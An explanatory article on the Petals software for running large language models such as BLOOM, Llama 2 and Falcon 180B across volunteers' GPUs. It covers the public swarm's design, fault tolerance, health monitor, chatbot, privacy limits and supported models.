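# The Petals public swarm, its chatbot and the models it supported

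## How volunteers' computers run one large model together

Petals is free software for running a large language model across many people's computers over the internet. Such a model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It consists almost entirely of similar layers, called transformer blocks, and every token passes through them in order. Petals has each volunteer's computer hold a few consecutive blocks on its graphics card, or GPU, so that a chain of computers together holds the whole model. The Petals package page advertised this as running models "at home, BitTorrent-style", after the file-sharing system whose users pass one another pieces of a file.

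A server is a computer that holds blocks and runs them for others. A client is a program that someone uses to get text from the model, and one computer can be both a server and a client. A swarm is all the servers and clients connected at a given time. The project kept a public swarm that anyone could join or use, and the volunteers who lent it their GPUs were not paid.

Eight researchers built the system. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) described its first version in *PETALS*. The researchers came from the Russian technology company Yandex, HSE University in Moscow, the University of Washington, and Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. Yandex Research's *Petals* (2023), a plain-language account of the project, also lists ENS Paris-Saclay and the Yandex School of Data Analysis. The work was part of BigScience, a research workshop that had just released a very large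 model.

That model, BLOOM-176B, was free to download but very hard to run. It has 176 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They fill 352 GB of GPU memory at the usual 16 bits each, while a large data-centre card of the time held 80 GB and a gaming card often held 8 GB. Computing speed was a much smaller obstacle. A gaming card such as the RTX 3070 could do the arithmetic for one BLOOM token in under a second if its memory could hold the model.

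A researcher without many expensive GPUs could use a hosted API, a company's service that runs a model on its own machines and answers requests over the internet. These services were easy to use but seldom let users inspect or alter what happened inside the model, and the company could withdraw it. The other option was offloading, which keeps the model in ordinary memory or on disk and loads its layers onto one GPU as they are needed. The whole model must then cross the link to the GPU for every token. Even with BLOOM compressed to 176 GB and a fast link carrying 256 gigabits (32 GB) a second, this takes 176 / 32 = 5.5 seconds per token. From a fast disk, it takes 22 seconds.

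With Petals the 176 GB stay where they are, on the volunteers' cards, and only a few kilobytes per token have to travel.

### The path of one token

Suppose somebody types "A cat sat" and wants BLOOM to continue the text. The client first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, by looking it up in a table of embeddings. BLOOM's table has 3.6 billion parameters, under 3% of the model, so a computer with 12 GB of ordinary memory can hold it without a GPU.

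By then, the client has found a chain of servers that together hold all of BLOOM's 70 blocks. It sends the vectors to the first server, which runs them through its own blocks, say 1 to 7, and returns the result. That server could also work out the typed words, so sensitive text calls for trusted servers. The second server continues from block 8, and the remaining servers run the later blocks in order. When the client receives the last block's output, it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks a token, perhaps "on". It then sends that token's vector through the same chain to produce the next one.

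Inside a block, the model processes each token using two vectors from every earlier token, a key and a value. Recomputing them would mean rerunning the whole text for every new token. Each server therefore stores the keys and values for its blocks in an attention cache in GPU memory, so after the opening prompt only the data for the newest token has to be sent between machines. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of that data as 24 KiB for a model with the dimensions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

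On a model of that size, the cache for one text of 2,048 tokens takes up 9.6 GB. Caches take up memory that the blocks also need, so space can run short even on good hardware. In *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models*, Sun, He and colleagues (2025) consider an 80 GB card holding 53 BLOOM blocks. It could compute fast enough for more than 80 simultaneous users, but its spare memory had room for only 21, even with short prompts and answers of 128 tokens.

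In early versions of Petals, every vector went back to the client between one server and the next. Servers began passing vectors directly to one another in version 2.0.0, according to the project's release notes (*Releases*), which saved a trip. The same version introduced a proper search for the fastest chain of servers, based on the delays between machines, each server's speed and its remaining cache memory. The 2022 paper had already described clients that measured delays and looked for the quickest path, but according to the release notes, clients before 2.0.0 "didn't properly choose geographically close and fast servers".

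The client receives the vectors that pass between servers, so its user can read them or insert extra layers, which most hosted APIs do not permit. This access also lets users fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular task. The client keeps the newly trained parameters and the servers' copy of the model never changes, so several people can train for different tasks on the same servers at once.

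### When a server drops out

When a volunteer switches off their machine, the attention cache on that server is lost. The client could then start the whole text again. Alternatively, the system could keep no caches and resend everything at every step, so that a failure would lose little work, but this would slow down all the other steps.

Petals adds a second cache, on the client's side, that stores every input the client has sent to each server. Suppose the server with blocks 8 to 14 goes offline after 300 tokens. The client removes it from its list, finds the fastest server (or short chain of servers) with the same blocks, and sends over the 300 stored inputs together. The replacement runs them through blocks 8 to 14 to rebuild the missing keys and values, and the text continues from token 301 without the other servers having to redo any work.

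In 2023 Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a smaller BLOOM, with 7.1 billion parameters, split into four stages on four GPUs. They made transfers between stages fail at random and measured the speed in steps a second, where one step processes one token. For texts of 1,024 tokens the results were these:

| Method | No failures | 1 failure in 1,000 transfers | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server caches, restart after a failure | 15.5 | 0.48 | not finished within an hour |
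| No caches | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Caches on servers and client (Petals) | 10.7 | 7.76 | 2.17 |

When nothing fails, the Petals method is about a third slower than ordinary caching, a gap the researchers blamed on less mature code. With one failure in a thousand transfers, the Petals method is faster. The benefit shrinks for short texts. At 128 tokens and one failure in a hundred, running with no caches was slightly faster than the Petals method (3.44 steps against 3.38). All four GPUs were in one computer, so these figures measure the recovery method without the delays of a real network.

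### How many servers a chain needs

The smallest graphics card that Petals accepted for BLOOM had 8 GB of memory. If every volunteer had one of those, the 352 GB model would need 352 / 8 = 44 servers in a row. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, shrinks BLOOM to about 176 GB when it uses 8 bits instead of 16, and the model then needs only 176 / 8 = 22 servers.

The price in quality was negligible. The method keeps the roughly 0.1% of values that are unusually large at 16 bits and compresses the rest, and BLOOM's average score on three standard language tests was 70.3 at 8 bits against 70.1 at 16. Speed fell by about 5% when the model handled a single text. (Later versions of Petals went down to 4 bits.)

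Both server counts are a little optimistic because Petals assigns whole blocks to servers. A BLOOM block takes about 5 GB at 16 bits, so an 8 GB card would hold only one of the 70. At 8 bits it could hold three, which would shorten the chain from 70 servers to 24 but leave hardly any space for attention caches. If anything, this strengthens the case for compression.

Why a shorter chain is faster can be read off the formula that Sun and colleagues fitted to Petals. After the first token, the time per token is

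$$\sum_{j} (t_j + k_j \tau_j)$$

where the sum runs over the servers in the chain, $t_j$ is the time for a round trip between the client and server $j$, $k_j$ is the number of blocks that the server runs, and $\tau_j$ is its computing time per block. For BLOOM the $k_j$ add up to 70 however many servers share the work, so on similar cards the computing time hardly changes. The round trips are an extra cost for each server. Going from 44 servers to 22 halves that cost. In 2022 Borzunov and colleagues wrote that it halves the delay as a whole, which is right only where the network accounts for nearly all of it.

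In later Petals benchmarks, raising the network's round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 added about 0.2 seconds per token with a chain of three servers and about 0.95 seconds with a chain of twelve.

A chain breaks if any one of its servers leaves, so longer chains are more likely to be interrupted. If each server independently has a 1% chance of dropping out during a reply, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.99⁴⁴, or about 36%, with 44 servers and about 20% with 22.

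### Which blocks a server takes

The client's cache helps only if another computer holds the missing blocks. The swarm must therefore keep every block available as members join and leave, without a central computer to assign the work.

Each server first measures how many tokens per second its GPU can process and how many its internet connection can carry. The lower figure is its throughput. The server lists this figure and the blocks it holds in a distributed hash table, a directory spread across the participants. A new server reads the directory and adds up, for each block, the throughput of all the servers that hold it. Every token must pass through every block, so the block with the lowest total limits the whole swarm, and the new server should host that block.

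The exact rule, for a model with totals $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ and a server with room for $K$ blocks, is to start at the block

$$\arg\min_i \; \text{sorted}([t_i, \ldots, t_{i+K-1}])$$

where the comparison goes by the lowest total in each stretch first, then the next lowest, and so on. Take five blocks with totals of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 40 and a server with room for three. Blocks 2 to 4 and blocks 3 to 5 both include the two weakest. The tie falls to blocks 2 to 4, because their third total is 20 and not 40. Borzunov and colleagues compared this rule with a search through all possible assignments and found that it usually reached 90–100% of the best total throughput.

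When servers leave, gaps may open that no newcomer is around to fill, so each server also checks from time to time whether it would be more useful elsewhere. If it finds a better set of consecutive blocks, it simulates how the other servers would rearrange themselves in response, and moves only if the swarm's throughput would rise by at least 20%. The threshold limits disruption, because a move wipes the attention caches for the server's old blocks, and users in the middle of a text have to rebuild those caches on other servers. The Petals release notes for version 1.1.1 mention a fix for "excess reassignments that were leading to the swarm downtime in the past".

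To test the scheme at scale, the researchers simulated a swarm of 206 virtual servers without GPUs. Each server had a random throughput of up to 100 tokens a second, had room for one to ten of BLOOM's 70 blocks, and switched on and off on a fixed schedule that imitated day and night. Between 100 and 110 servers were active at the peaks and only 15 to 25 at the low points. At an average of 5.5 blocks each, the servers active at the low points could hold about 80 to 140 blocks, or one to two copies of the model, which left little room for placing blocks badly.

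When blocks were placed at random, the swarm had no complete chain most of the time, so its throughput was zero for those periods. When servers chose their blocks well on arrival but never switched afterwards, throughput was reasonable while more servers kept joining but fell quickly once servers began to leave. Only full rebalancing kept the model complete throughout, with throughput mostly within 10–15% of the theoretical maximum. Lowering the rebalancing threshold to 1% made servers swap blocks far more often, while higher thresholds slightly reduced throughput at its peaks.

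That maximum is for total tokens per second, which can be high even when individual users wait longer than they need to. Sun and colleagues tried to minimize the time per request instead. They proved that choosing the best blocks and the best chains together is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Petals' rules were good at keeping a swarm running, but in controlled experiments and simulations, Sun and colleagues' approximate algorithm cut the time per request by 60–80% compared with those rules.

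### Fourteen servers on two continents

To test the system under real conditions, Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM-176B on 14 servers in Europe and North America, some owned by individuals and others by university labs. The servers used a mix of gaming and workstation graphics cards, and their connection speeds ranged from 100 to 1,000 megabits a second. Four servers were behind firewalls and needed other machines to relay their traffic. The table compares the result with other ways of running the same model. Its last column gives the speed of reading through 64 existing texts at once, the kind of work that fine-tuning involves.

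| Set-up for BLOOM-176B | One text, steps a second | 64 texts together, tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Three 80 GB cards in one machine | 2.46 | 279.5 |
| Petals, three such cards on a fast network | 1.71 | 253.6 |
| Petals, 14 real servers | 0.83 | 179.4 |
| Offloading, best possible | 0.18 | 170.3 |
| Offloading, measured on an 80 GB card | 0.05 | 152.4 |

At 0.83 steps a second, Petals produces a new token about every 1.2 seconds, compared with every 5.5 seconds for offloading at its theoretical best. This is slow for a conversation, but a person can follow it. Petals has this advantage when generating a single text. With 64 texts together, its lead nearly disappears because offloading loads each layer once and uses it for all of them. Yandex Research likewise presented Petals as the choice for interactive use, with offloading ahead on bulk work.

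Only one client was using the 14 servers when it got 0.83 steps a second. In a separate run, ten clients shared ten servers with RTX 3090 gaming cards over a simulated network with 100-millisecond delays. Each client got 0.34 steps a second, still almost twice the best speed possible with offloading.

All these results come from 2022 and 2023 papers and reflect the hardware of those years. The server counts do not show how many computers belonged to the public swarm, because the 14 servers were part of a benchmark and the 206 were simulated.

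## The health monitor, the chatbot and private swarms

People needed a swarm that was already running to use a large model without gathering a dozen machines. An early introduction to the project, *Decentralized platform for running 100B+ language models*, promised "a public swarm open to everyone" in November 2022. Readers could sign up for an email about the launch or fill in a form to donate GPU time. In the meantime, they could set up private swarms.

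The public swarm was running by 2 January 2023, when the programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote in a blog post, *2nd January 2023*, that Petals had "worked exactly as advertised". He had used it from Google Colab, a service that runs Python code on Google's machines, after downloading 8 GB of the 352 GB model.

### Hosting, programming or opening a web page

Hosting blocks had the highest requirements. Borzunov and colleagues asked for a GPU with 8 GB of memory, 16 GB of RAM and a connection of 100 megabits a second. On Linux, three commands installed the software and started a server, which then chose and downloaded its blocks automatically. Windows users had to run the software inside a Linux environment, but Macs could host without one from version 2.2.0.

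According to Petals' July 2023 *FAQ*, each BLOOM block took about 3 GB of GPU memory at 8-bit precision, including attention caches for four people generating texts of the maximum length at once. Temporary data took another 2–3 GB per card, so an 8 GB card could host only one or two blocks. A server that changed blocks often could use up to 350 GB of disk space, although its owner could set a limit or restrict the server to particular blocks. Hosts who used the model themselves got faster replies because part of it ran on their own machine.

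Calling a model from Python took fewer than ten lines of code and no GPU. A client with 20 GB of RAM got a BLOOM token every one or two seconds, while a client with 10 GB usually took three or four seconds per token. The requirements later fell for some models. Petals 2.1.0, for example, cut the client's download for Stable Beluga 2, a variant of Llama 2, from about 20 GB to 1.05 GB and the RAM it needed from about 20 GB to 4 GB.

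The chatbot's web page required only a browser.

### Servers behind home routers

A server has to accept requests from strangers, but home routers and firewalls normally block connections started from outside. At first, many hosts had to change their router's settings by hand. Version 1.1.0 removed this step by introducing automatic relays. If a server cannot accept incoming connections, it connects to a relay, which is another server with a public address. The server keeps this connection open, and the relay uses it to pass on clients' requests.

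The same release announced the chatbot, so the release probably came out on or after 28 December 2022. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue entry for the chatbot's code, lists that as the date the repository was created.

Relays let more people take part, but servers that used them were slower, and requests to them failed more often. According to Borzunov's notes on a code change, these servers also caused problems when they stored parts of the distributed hash table, the swarm's shared directory. If the swarm lost contact with them, clients could fail to find any server for a block that was online, and other servers would all move to the same place to fill the apparent gap. Version 1.1.1 addressed this by storing the directory mainly on servers that others could reach directly.

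### Reading the health monitor

The health monitor is a web page, health.petals.dev, that shows who is serving what. Servers publish their state in the distributed hash table, and the monitor reads it from there. In the text version of the page, each server has a row with the end of its ID, its throughput and a bar as long as the model. Marks on the bar show which blocks the server holds and what state it is in. Petals uses four of them:

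| Mark | State | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| # | Online | The server is ready for requests |
| J | Joining | The server is still loading its blocks |
| ? | Unreachable | A router, firewall or port setting blocks connections |
| _ | Offline | The server has just disconnected |

An example in the monitor's documentation shows eight servers under the heading "Swarm state: healthy". At least two servers hold each of BLOOM's first 45 blocks, but a single server holds all of the last 25. If that server left, nobody could use the model until other servers had loaded those blocks. "Healthy" evidently meant that every block was online, even if only one server held it.

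The monitor also tested whether servers could be reached. Before a server announced that it was online, it had the monitor try to connect to it. This caught servers that ran properly but that no client could have reached.

From version 2.0.0, servers published much more information about themselves, including detailed speed measurements and the delays to other servers that might come next in a chain. The monitor could now get all of this from the directory without contacting each server. The version also added a "Contributor" column, where anyone hosting ten or more blocks could display a name or a link, such as one to a company or social media account.

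Ten BLOOM blocks at 8 bits needed more than 30 GB of GPU memory, which ruled out a 24 GB gaming card such as the RTX 3090. Hosting ten blocks was much easier with Llama 2, which the public swarm hosted by then. In a benchmark by Borzunov and colleagues, three 16 GB cards held all 80 blocks of the 70-billion-parameter version at 4 bits. The project also planned to reward hosts with "bloom points" that they could spend on faster service, but it was still working on these in July 2023.

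The monitor is good evidence of which blocks were online at a given moment, but it counts servers, not people. Petals advised owners of several GPUs to run a separate server on each, so one volunteer could fill several rows. Names were optional. The page doesn't list clients, so it doesn't show how many people used the swarm. Even a count of clients would have missed most of the chatbot's visitors, because they all went through the project's own client.

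### The chatbot and its endpoints

The chatbot was at chat.petals.ml and later chat.petals.dev. Its frontend, a page in the visitor's browser, displayed the conversation. Its backend, a web server, ran the Petals client for the visitor and sent the model's text back to the browser.

The chatbot was the easiest way to try Petals because visitors did not need a GPU. Volunteers' GPUs ran the model's blocks, and the backend did everything else. The backend did not need a GPU either. According to the Petals 1.1.0 release notes, a client on a suitable CPU ran almost as fast as one with a GPU, and the project used a cheap rented machine of this kind for the chatbot. Each conversation used the volunteers' capacity without adding to it, since hosting blocks required a separate program that the web page did not install.

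The early chatbot ran the original BLOOM, which had not been trained to answer questions, and the developers told people not to expect it to behave like ChatGPT. Until version 1.1.4, a bug also limited the backend to one network request at a time, which slowed it when several people were chatting. Once the chatbot was running Llama 2, version 2.0.1 allowed conversations of up to 8,192 tokens.

Other programs could also use the backend through its HTTP and WebSocket endpoints, the addresses where it received requests. The HTTP endpoint returned an answer to each request, while the WebSocket endpoint kept the connection open so that text could arrive piece by piece. Developers could build an app on the project's endpoints without installing Petals, or run a copy of the backend on their own machine, also without a GPU.

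Relying on the project's endpoints was risky for a commercial product because the volunteers could leave at any time and one person, Borzunov, did almost all the work on the backend. He made 106 of the 115 recorded changes to the chatbot's code, according to Ecosyste.ms. The project described the public swarm as "designed for research and academic use".

At least one outside tool, LiteLLM, added support for Petals. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programmers call models from many providers with the same command, which made Petals easier to add to existing software. Its documentation lists Stable Beluga 2 and LLaMA-65B as Petals models. Programmers had to install the Petals package, so the client ran on their own computers and requests did not go through the chatbot's backend.

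### Who could read or alter a text

BLOOM's embedding table is part of the published model, so anyone can download it. A server with the first block can use the table to turn the vectors it receives back into tokens and recover the user's whole prompt. It can recover the reply the same way, since the new tokens pass through it too. People who used the chatbot also had to trust its backend, which received their messages as plain text.

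A server could also return wrong results, either because it was faulty or because its owner wanted to influence other people's output. The client could not tell from a vector alone whether a server had calculated it correctly. The Petals project therefore asked developers testing changes to the server code to keep their servers off the public swarm.

In the 2023 design by Borzunov and colleagues, a server sends its output to both the client and the next server. The client and next server can then compare checksums, short codes calculated from the data, to detect whether they received different vectors. This check would not detect a wrong vector if the server had sent the same one to both.

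Volunteers ran a smaller risk. Hosting a server did not let others run their own code on the volunteer's computer, according to Petals.

From version 1.1.3, users could get some protection by giving the client a list of the only servers it could use. This worked only if those servers together held every block. From version 2.1.0, users could instead exclude particular servers, using IDs copied from the health monitor.

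Blocking helps only against servers that somebody has already caught, and it is easy to evade. According to Petals' *Launch your own swarm*, the software generates a new ID at every start unless the owner has set it to keep the old one in a file. For sensitive data, the project advised people to set up a private swarm instead of using the public one.

Other defences were only proposals. In 2022 Borzunov and colleagues suggested that servers could deposit points as a pledge and publish a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each input and output. Anyone with the same input could repeat the calculation and would receive the pledge if a trusted third party confirmed that the results differed. The scheme depended on the points system, which was still unfinished in July 2023.

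Their 2023 paper instead proposed validators that would send test requests that looked like ordinary ones and ban any server that answered wrongly. It also suggested that clients could run the same text through several separate chains and compare the results. That would make wrong output easier to spot, but it would multiply the work and let more strangers read the text.

None of these proposals would stop the first server from reading a prompt. The researchers suggested that secure multi-party computation, in which several machines calculate together without any of them seeing the data, or special hardware might prevent this, but they left both to future work.

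### Setting up a private swarm

A private swarm runs the same software as the public one, but its members connect to a different set of starting addresses. Petals had a guide to setting one up online by 27 November 2022. Hosting BLOOM at 8 bits takes about 200 GB of GPU memory in total, or nine cards with 24 GB each. The version of the guide from July 2023 has four steps:

1. Start one or more bootstrap peers. These are machines without GPUs that stay online, help new members find the swarm and can act as relays. Each prints its address when it starts.
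2. Start the GPU servers and give them these addresses. They then divide up the blocks as they would in the public swarm.
3. Put the same addresses into the Python code of each client.
4. If desired, start a separate health monitor and chatbot, with the addresses in their configuration files. The monitor then shows the private swarm instead of the public one.

A group with reliable GPU machines can start a new swarm from its first server, without bootstrap peers. New members can join as long as at least one of the starting addresses they were given still works.

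If all the machines are on one local network, none of them needs a public address. This is also safer, because the guide describes no password or other check on who joins. A group whose servers accept connections from the internet would need another barrier, such as a firewall.

The Petals developers recommended testing code changes on a private swarm of two servers on a single GPU, each holding 12 blocks of a miniature BLOOM. For larger swarms, Borzunov and colleagues imagined several research labs or small companies pooling their GPUs to process a confidential dataset they shared. No named lab or company is known to have used a private swarm for its own work, but some may have gone unnoticed because private swarms do not appear on the public monitor.

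## Supported models, from BLOOM to Llama 2, Falcon 180B and Mixtral

A supported model is one that the Petals code can run, even if nobody hosts it. A model is served when all its blocks are online in a swarm, so that people can use it. Between 2022 and 2024 the developers expanded support from one model family, BLOOM, to four. Petals supported Llama and Falcon by v2.2.0, released on 6 September 2023. The developers added Mixtral and Llama 3.1 to the main code in 2024 but never included them in a release.

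### BLOOM and BLOOMZ

BLOOM was trained only to predict the next token in ordinary text. When a visitor typed a question into the first chatbot, the model produced a likely continuation, which could be an answer, another question or a change of subject. The Petals team admitted that it "often went off-topic instead of actually doing the task you asked".

BLOOMZ is a version of BLOOM that BigScience trained further to follow instructions without seeing examples first. It has the same size and structure as BLOOM, so hosts and users only had to change the model name to switch. It became the chatbot's default in version 1.1.2.

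There is good evidence that the public swarm served both BLOOM and BLOOMZ. Willison had used BLOOM through it by 2 January 2023. Later that month, Borzunov (2023) told people on Hugging Face's forum, in *A way to inference and fine-tune BLOOMZ-176B from Google Colab or locally*, that they could run BLOOMZ through the swarm at one to two seconds per token. He thought this might be useful because the free hosted API was unavailable. The licence for both models allowed free use, including commercial use, but banned use for a list of harmful purposes.

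Supporting BLOOMZ as well as BLOOM required more memory from the volunteers. The further training had changed BLOOM's own parameters, so a server holding BLOOM blocks could not serve BLOOMZ users. At 8 bits, a complete copy of both models took 352 GB in total.

The next few releases made the same models easier to host. Version 1.1.2 sped up servers by up to 30%, although the swarm benefited only as hosts upgraded and restarted. Version 1.1.4 added 8-bit hosting on older NVIDIA cards and halved the time servers took to load their blocks from disk. Version 1.1.5 halved the network traffic for fine-tuning. BLOOM remained slow, and in 2023 the project's README, the introductory text on its code page, still listed BLOOM's speed as about one token per second.

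### Llama and the rewrite in version 2.0.0

Petals 2.0.0 came out in July 2023, and the developers called it their largest release so far. It added Meta's LLaMA, with up to 65 billion parameters, and Llama 2, with up to 70 billion. Both were much smaller than BLOOM and among the strongest downloadable models in mid-2023.

Until then, somebody had to convert each model into a special Petals format before anyone could host it. According to Petals' *Commit Graph*, a log of code changes, Borzunov removed this step in the same change that added LLaMA. Servers now downloaded the files with their blocks directly from Hugging Face, and clients downloaded only the files with the embeddings. He also separated the code for each model family from the shared code, which made new families simpler to add.

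According to the log, the new method caused a small problem because several people had uploaded their own copies of LLaMA-65B to Hugging Face, with minor differences. If Petals had treated each copy as a separate model, hosts of different copies could not have formed a chain together. Petals therefore ignored the uploader's name when it listed blocks in the distributed hash table.

The release also introduced 4-bit quantization. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the format that Petals chose, NormalFloat, places more of them near zero, where most of a model's parameters lie. *QLoRA*, a 2023 paper by Petals contributor Tim Dettmers and others, introduced the method. The Petals team reported that using 4 bits instead of 8 reduced GPU memory use by about 40%, and so required about 40% fewer servers. It also made generating single texts about twice as fast, with a relatively small loss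 of quality. The memory saving was below 50% probably because attention caches and temporary data stay the same size when the parameters shrink by half. The speedup makes sense because a GPU has to read all its blocks from memory for every token, and smaller blocks take less time to read.

Servers could now also load adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour without altering its original parameters. One adapter, Guanaco, turned LLaMA-65B into a chatbot that followed instructions. A client requested the adapter when it connected, and a server that had loaded it could serve plain LLaMA to one person and Guanaco to another from the same blocks. Unlike BLOOM and BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Guanaco did not require the swarm to host two full models.

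This version let servers send data directly to each other, which helped most when a client was far from the servers it used. It also added a search for the fastest chain of servers, which replaced version 1.1.1's weak preference for servers with more blocks.

According to the release notes, the public swarm was hosting LLaMA-65B, Llama 2 70B and the chat version of Llama 2 70B at the time of the release. Meta licensed LLaMA for non-commercial research only, whereas the Llama 2 licence permitted commercial use by all but the largest companies. People still had to request access from Meta and log in to Hugging Face before they could run or host Llama 2 through Petals, but chatbot visitors did not.

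### How fast Llama 2 ran

The developers said the Llama models ran at up to 5–6 tokens a second on the public swarm, several times faster than BLOOM. In a controlled test of Llama 2 70B, Borzunov and colleagues measured less than half that speed.

They split the model, quantized to 4 bits, across three servers, each with a T4, a modest data-centre card with 16 GB of memory. On a one-gigabit-a-second network with delays under 5 milliseconds, a single client generated 2.29 tokens a second, about 16 times as fast as the 0.139 achieved with offloading. At 100 megabits a second with 100-millisecond delays, the client still generated 1.57 tokens a second. When three clients used the servers at once on the faster network, each generated 2.02.

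The two results are compatible because the hardware was different. At 6 tokens a second, each token takes 167 milliseconds, including internet delays, whereas the T4s took 437 milliseconds with hardly any delay. Some volunteers must therefore have had much faster cards than a T4. The public figure is also a best case, given as "up to", and the project published it without the length of the texts, the number of users or an average. The controlled test is the better guide to the advantage over offloading, while the public figure gives an idea of the speed a user could get when fast servers were available.

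As with BLOOM, the advantage over offloading applied to single texts. With a batch of 64 texts, the three T4s processed 155 tokens a second, compared with 140 for offloading. With 100-millisecond delays, their speed fell to 129 tokens a second.

Llama 2 70B also made long conversations cheaper. It shares keys and values within each block in a way that shrinks the attention cache to an eighth of the usual size. For a text of 8,192 tokens, a model with 80 blocks and vectors of 8,192 numbers would normally need

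$$8{,}192 \times 80 \times 2 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 21.5 \text{ GB}$$

across the whole chain, where the first 2 stands for the key and the value and the last for the two bytes that each number takes up. Llama 2 70B needs about 2.7 GB. This is why version 2.0.1 could raise its limit to 8,192 tokens. That version also split long prompts into chunks, because servers had been running out of memory when they processed them in one go.

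### Stable Beluga 2, the most popular model

Stable Beluga 2 is a version of Llama 2 70B that Stability AI trained further to follow instructions. Petals' *v2.1.0* (2023), dated 24 August, called it "the most popular model at the moment". It gave no user numbers, but the remark implies that the public swarm was serving the model. The README used Stable Beluga 2 as the example for running and hosting a model.

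Stable Beluga 2 may have been popular partly because it was convenient. According to the README, people had to request access and log in to use Llama 2 itself, but the example with Stable Beluga 2 worked without either step. However, its licence was narrower than Llama 2's, as Stability AI allowed only non-commercial use.

At first a client had to download about 20 GB to use the model, even though it ran none of the blocks. Petals could download individual files but not parts of a file, so a client that needed the embeddings also had to download everything stored with them. The developers cut the download to 1.05 GB by repacking the model into new files.

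The new size is almost exactly that of the embeddings, so there was hardly anything else left to remove. Llama 2 has two embedding tables, each with a vector of 8,192 numbers for every one of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. One is used to turn tokens into vectors and the other to calculate the probabilities of the next token. At two bytes per number, the tables take up 32,000 × 8,192 × 2 × 2 bytes, or 1.05 GB.

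Hosts also had half as much to download, and their servers loaded the model much faster. The repacked files were compatible with the originals, so clients and servers with either version could work together in the same swarm.

Before version 2.1.0, a prompt of several thousand tokens could stop a server from responding to everyone else for a few seconds. Version 2.1.0 also let servers handle short requests in the middle of a long one, so other users' text kept appearing token by token.

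### Falcon 180B and its licence

Falcon 180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, was slightly larger than BLOOM. Petals 2.2.0 supported it on the day it came out, 6 September 2023. Borzunov had tested the new code on Falcon-40B, an earlier, smaller model in the same family. The developers rewrote part of the code for Falcon's blocks, which made it up to 40% faster on recent GPUs.

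The chatbot ran the chat version of Falcon 180B at about 2 tokens a second. Every block was therefore online on the first day, but it is unclear whether volunteers had provided the GPUs or the developers had arranged them for the launch. Volunteers with Macs could contribute little to Falcon because only Llama-based models ran efficiently on Apple's M1 and M2 chips, and Petals advised them to host only those models.

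Falcon-40B had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and anyone could load it from Python. Falcon 180B had a custom licence, written by TII, that restricted offering the model to others as a service. The developers were unsure whether it allowed them to provide a Python interface for generating text and fine-tuning, so they kept the model in the chatbot only and asked TII to clarify.

This removed much of what distinguished Petals from a hosted API, since chatbot visitors could only exchange messages with the model. Later versions of the README listed "Falcon (40B+)" among the models for Python. Taken literally, that would include Falcon 180B, but those versions did not mention an answer from TII.

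In *Update README.md (#520)*, from about autumn 2023, Borzunov gave Falcon 180B's speed as up to 4 tokens a second. The swarm had not necessarily become twice as fast, because the earlier figure was an approximate speed on the first day and the new one was a maximum. In the same edit he removed BLOOM's speed and benchmark table from the README. The project now used Llama 2 and Falcon to advertise itself.

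Anyone could already host a model with the architecture of BLOOM, Llama or Falcon if its licence permitted this. With version 2.2.0, the health monitor began automatically listing models hosted this way, under the label "not officially supported".

### Mixtral and Llama 3.1 405B

Artem Chumachenko, another Petals researcher, added Mixtral to the main code in spring 2024. Mixtral is a family of models from the French company Mistral AI, released under Apache 2.0. Each of its blocks contains eight sub-networks, called experts, and sends every token through only two of them. This greatly reduces computation, but a server must still hold all eight experts because the next token may need different ones. Volunteers' graphics cards were mostly fast enough but short of memory, so Mixtral did little to relieve their main limitation.

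In July 2024 the README first listed the smaller model, Mixtral 8x7B, and then the larger 8x22B. The program code did not change between these two versions, and neither version included a speed for Mixtral or a statement that anyone was hosting it.

Llama 3.1 also dates from July 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, more than twice as many as BLOOM. The existing Llama code could not run Llama 3.1 correctly at first, because the new model uses a different setting for the calculation that encodes each token's position in the text. Petals warned on its page that support was "still under construction" and promised a fix within a day. The next versions of the page dropped the warning and used the 405-billion-parameter model as the example for both running and hosting.

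An example command is weak evidence that the public swarm ever had the whole model online. The final README, Petals' *Run large language models at home, BitTorrent-style*, also invited people to try Llama in the chatbot, but it still gave speeds only for Llama 2 70B and Falcon 180B. Meta again required people to request access before downloading Llama 3.1.

The 2024 code also included speculative generation, meant to speed up slow chains. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so a good draft yields several tokens from one trip through the servers. When the large model rejects part of a draft, the client has to go back a few tokens, so the developers added a way to do this without restarting the text.

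No tagged release followed version 2.2.0. Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "volunteer-computing" keyword* still listed it as the latest package in May 2024, eight months after its publication. In November 2026, the package index offered 2.2.0.post1, a minor correction. Anyone who installed that package got software without Mixtral. The README's commands avoided this problem by installing the main code directly from GitHub. Developers could also copy the main code into their own versions, as AiSatoshiBasilisk (2024) did on 1 October in *Merge branch 'bigscience-workshop:main' into main*. The original had last been updated on 7 September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms.

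### How many servers each model needed

A model takes up 1 GB per billion parameters at 8 bits and half as much at 4 bits. The figures in the following table are calculated from the weights (the stored parameters) alone, by dividing their size by the 8 GB of memory on a small gaming card and rounding up. BLOOM is at 8 bits, as Petals originally ran it, and the other models are at 4 bits, the default for Llama.

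| Model | Parameters (billions) | Bits | Weights (GB) | Minimum number of 8 GB servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM or BLOOMZ | 176 | 8 | 176 | 22 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 | 4 | 32.5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B or Stable Beluga 2 | 70 | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Falcon-40B | 40 | 4 | 20 | 3 |
| Falcon 180B | 180 | 4 | 90 | 12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 | 4 | 23.5 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 | 4 | 70.5 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 4 | 202.5 | 26 |

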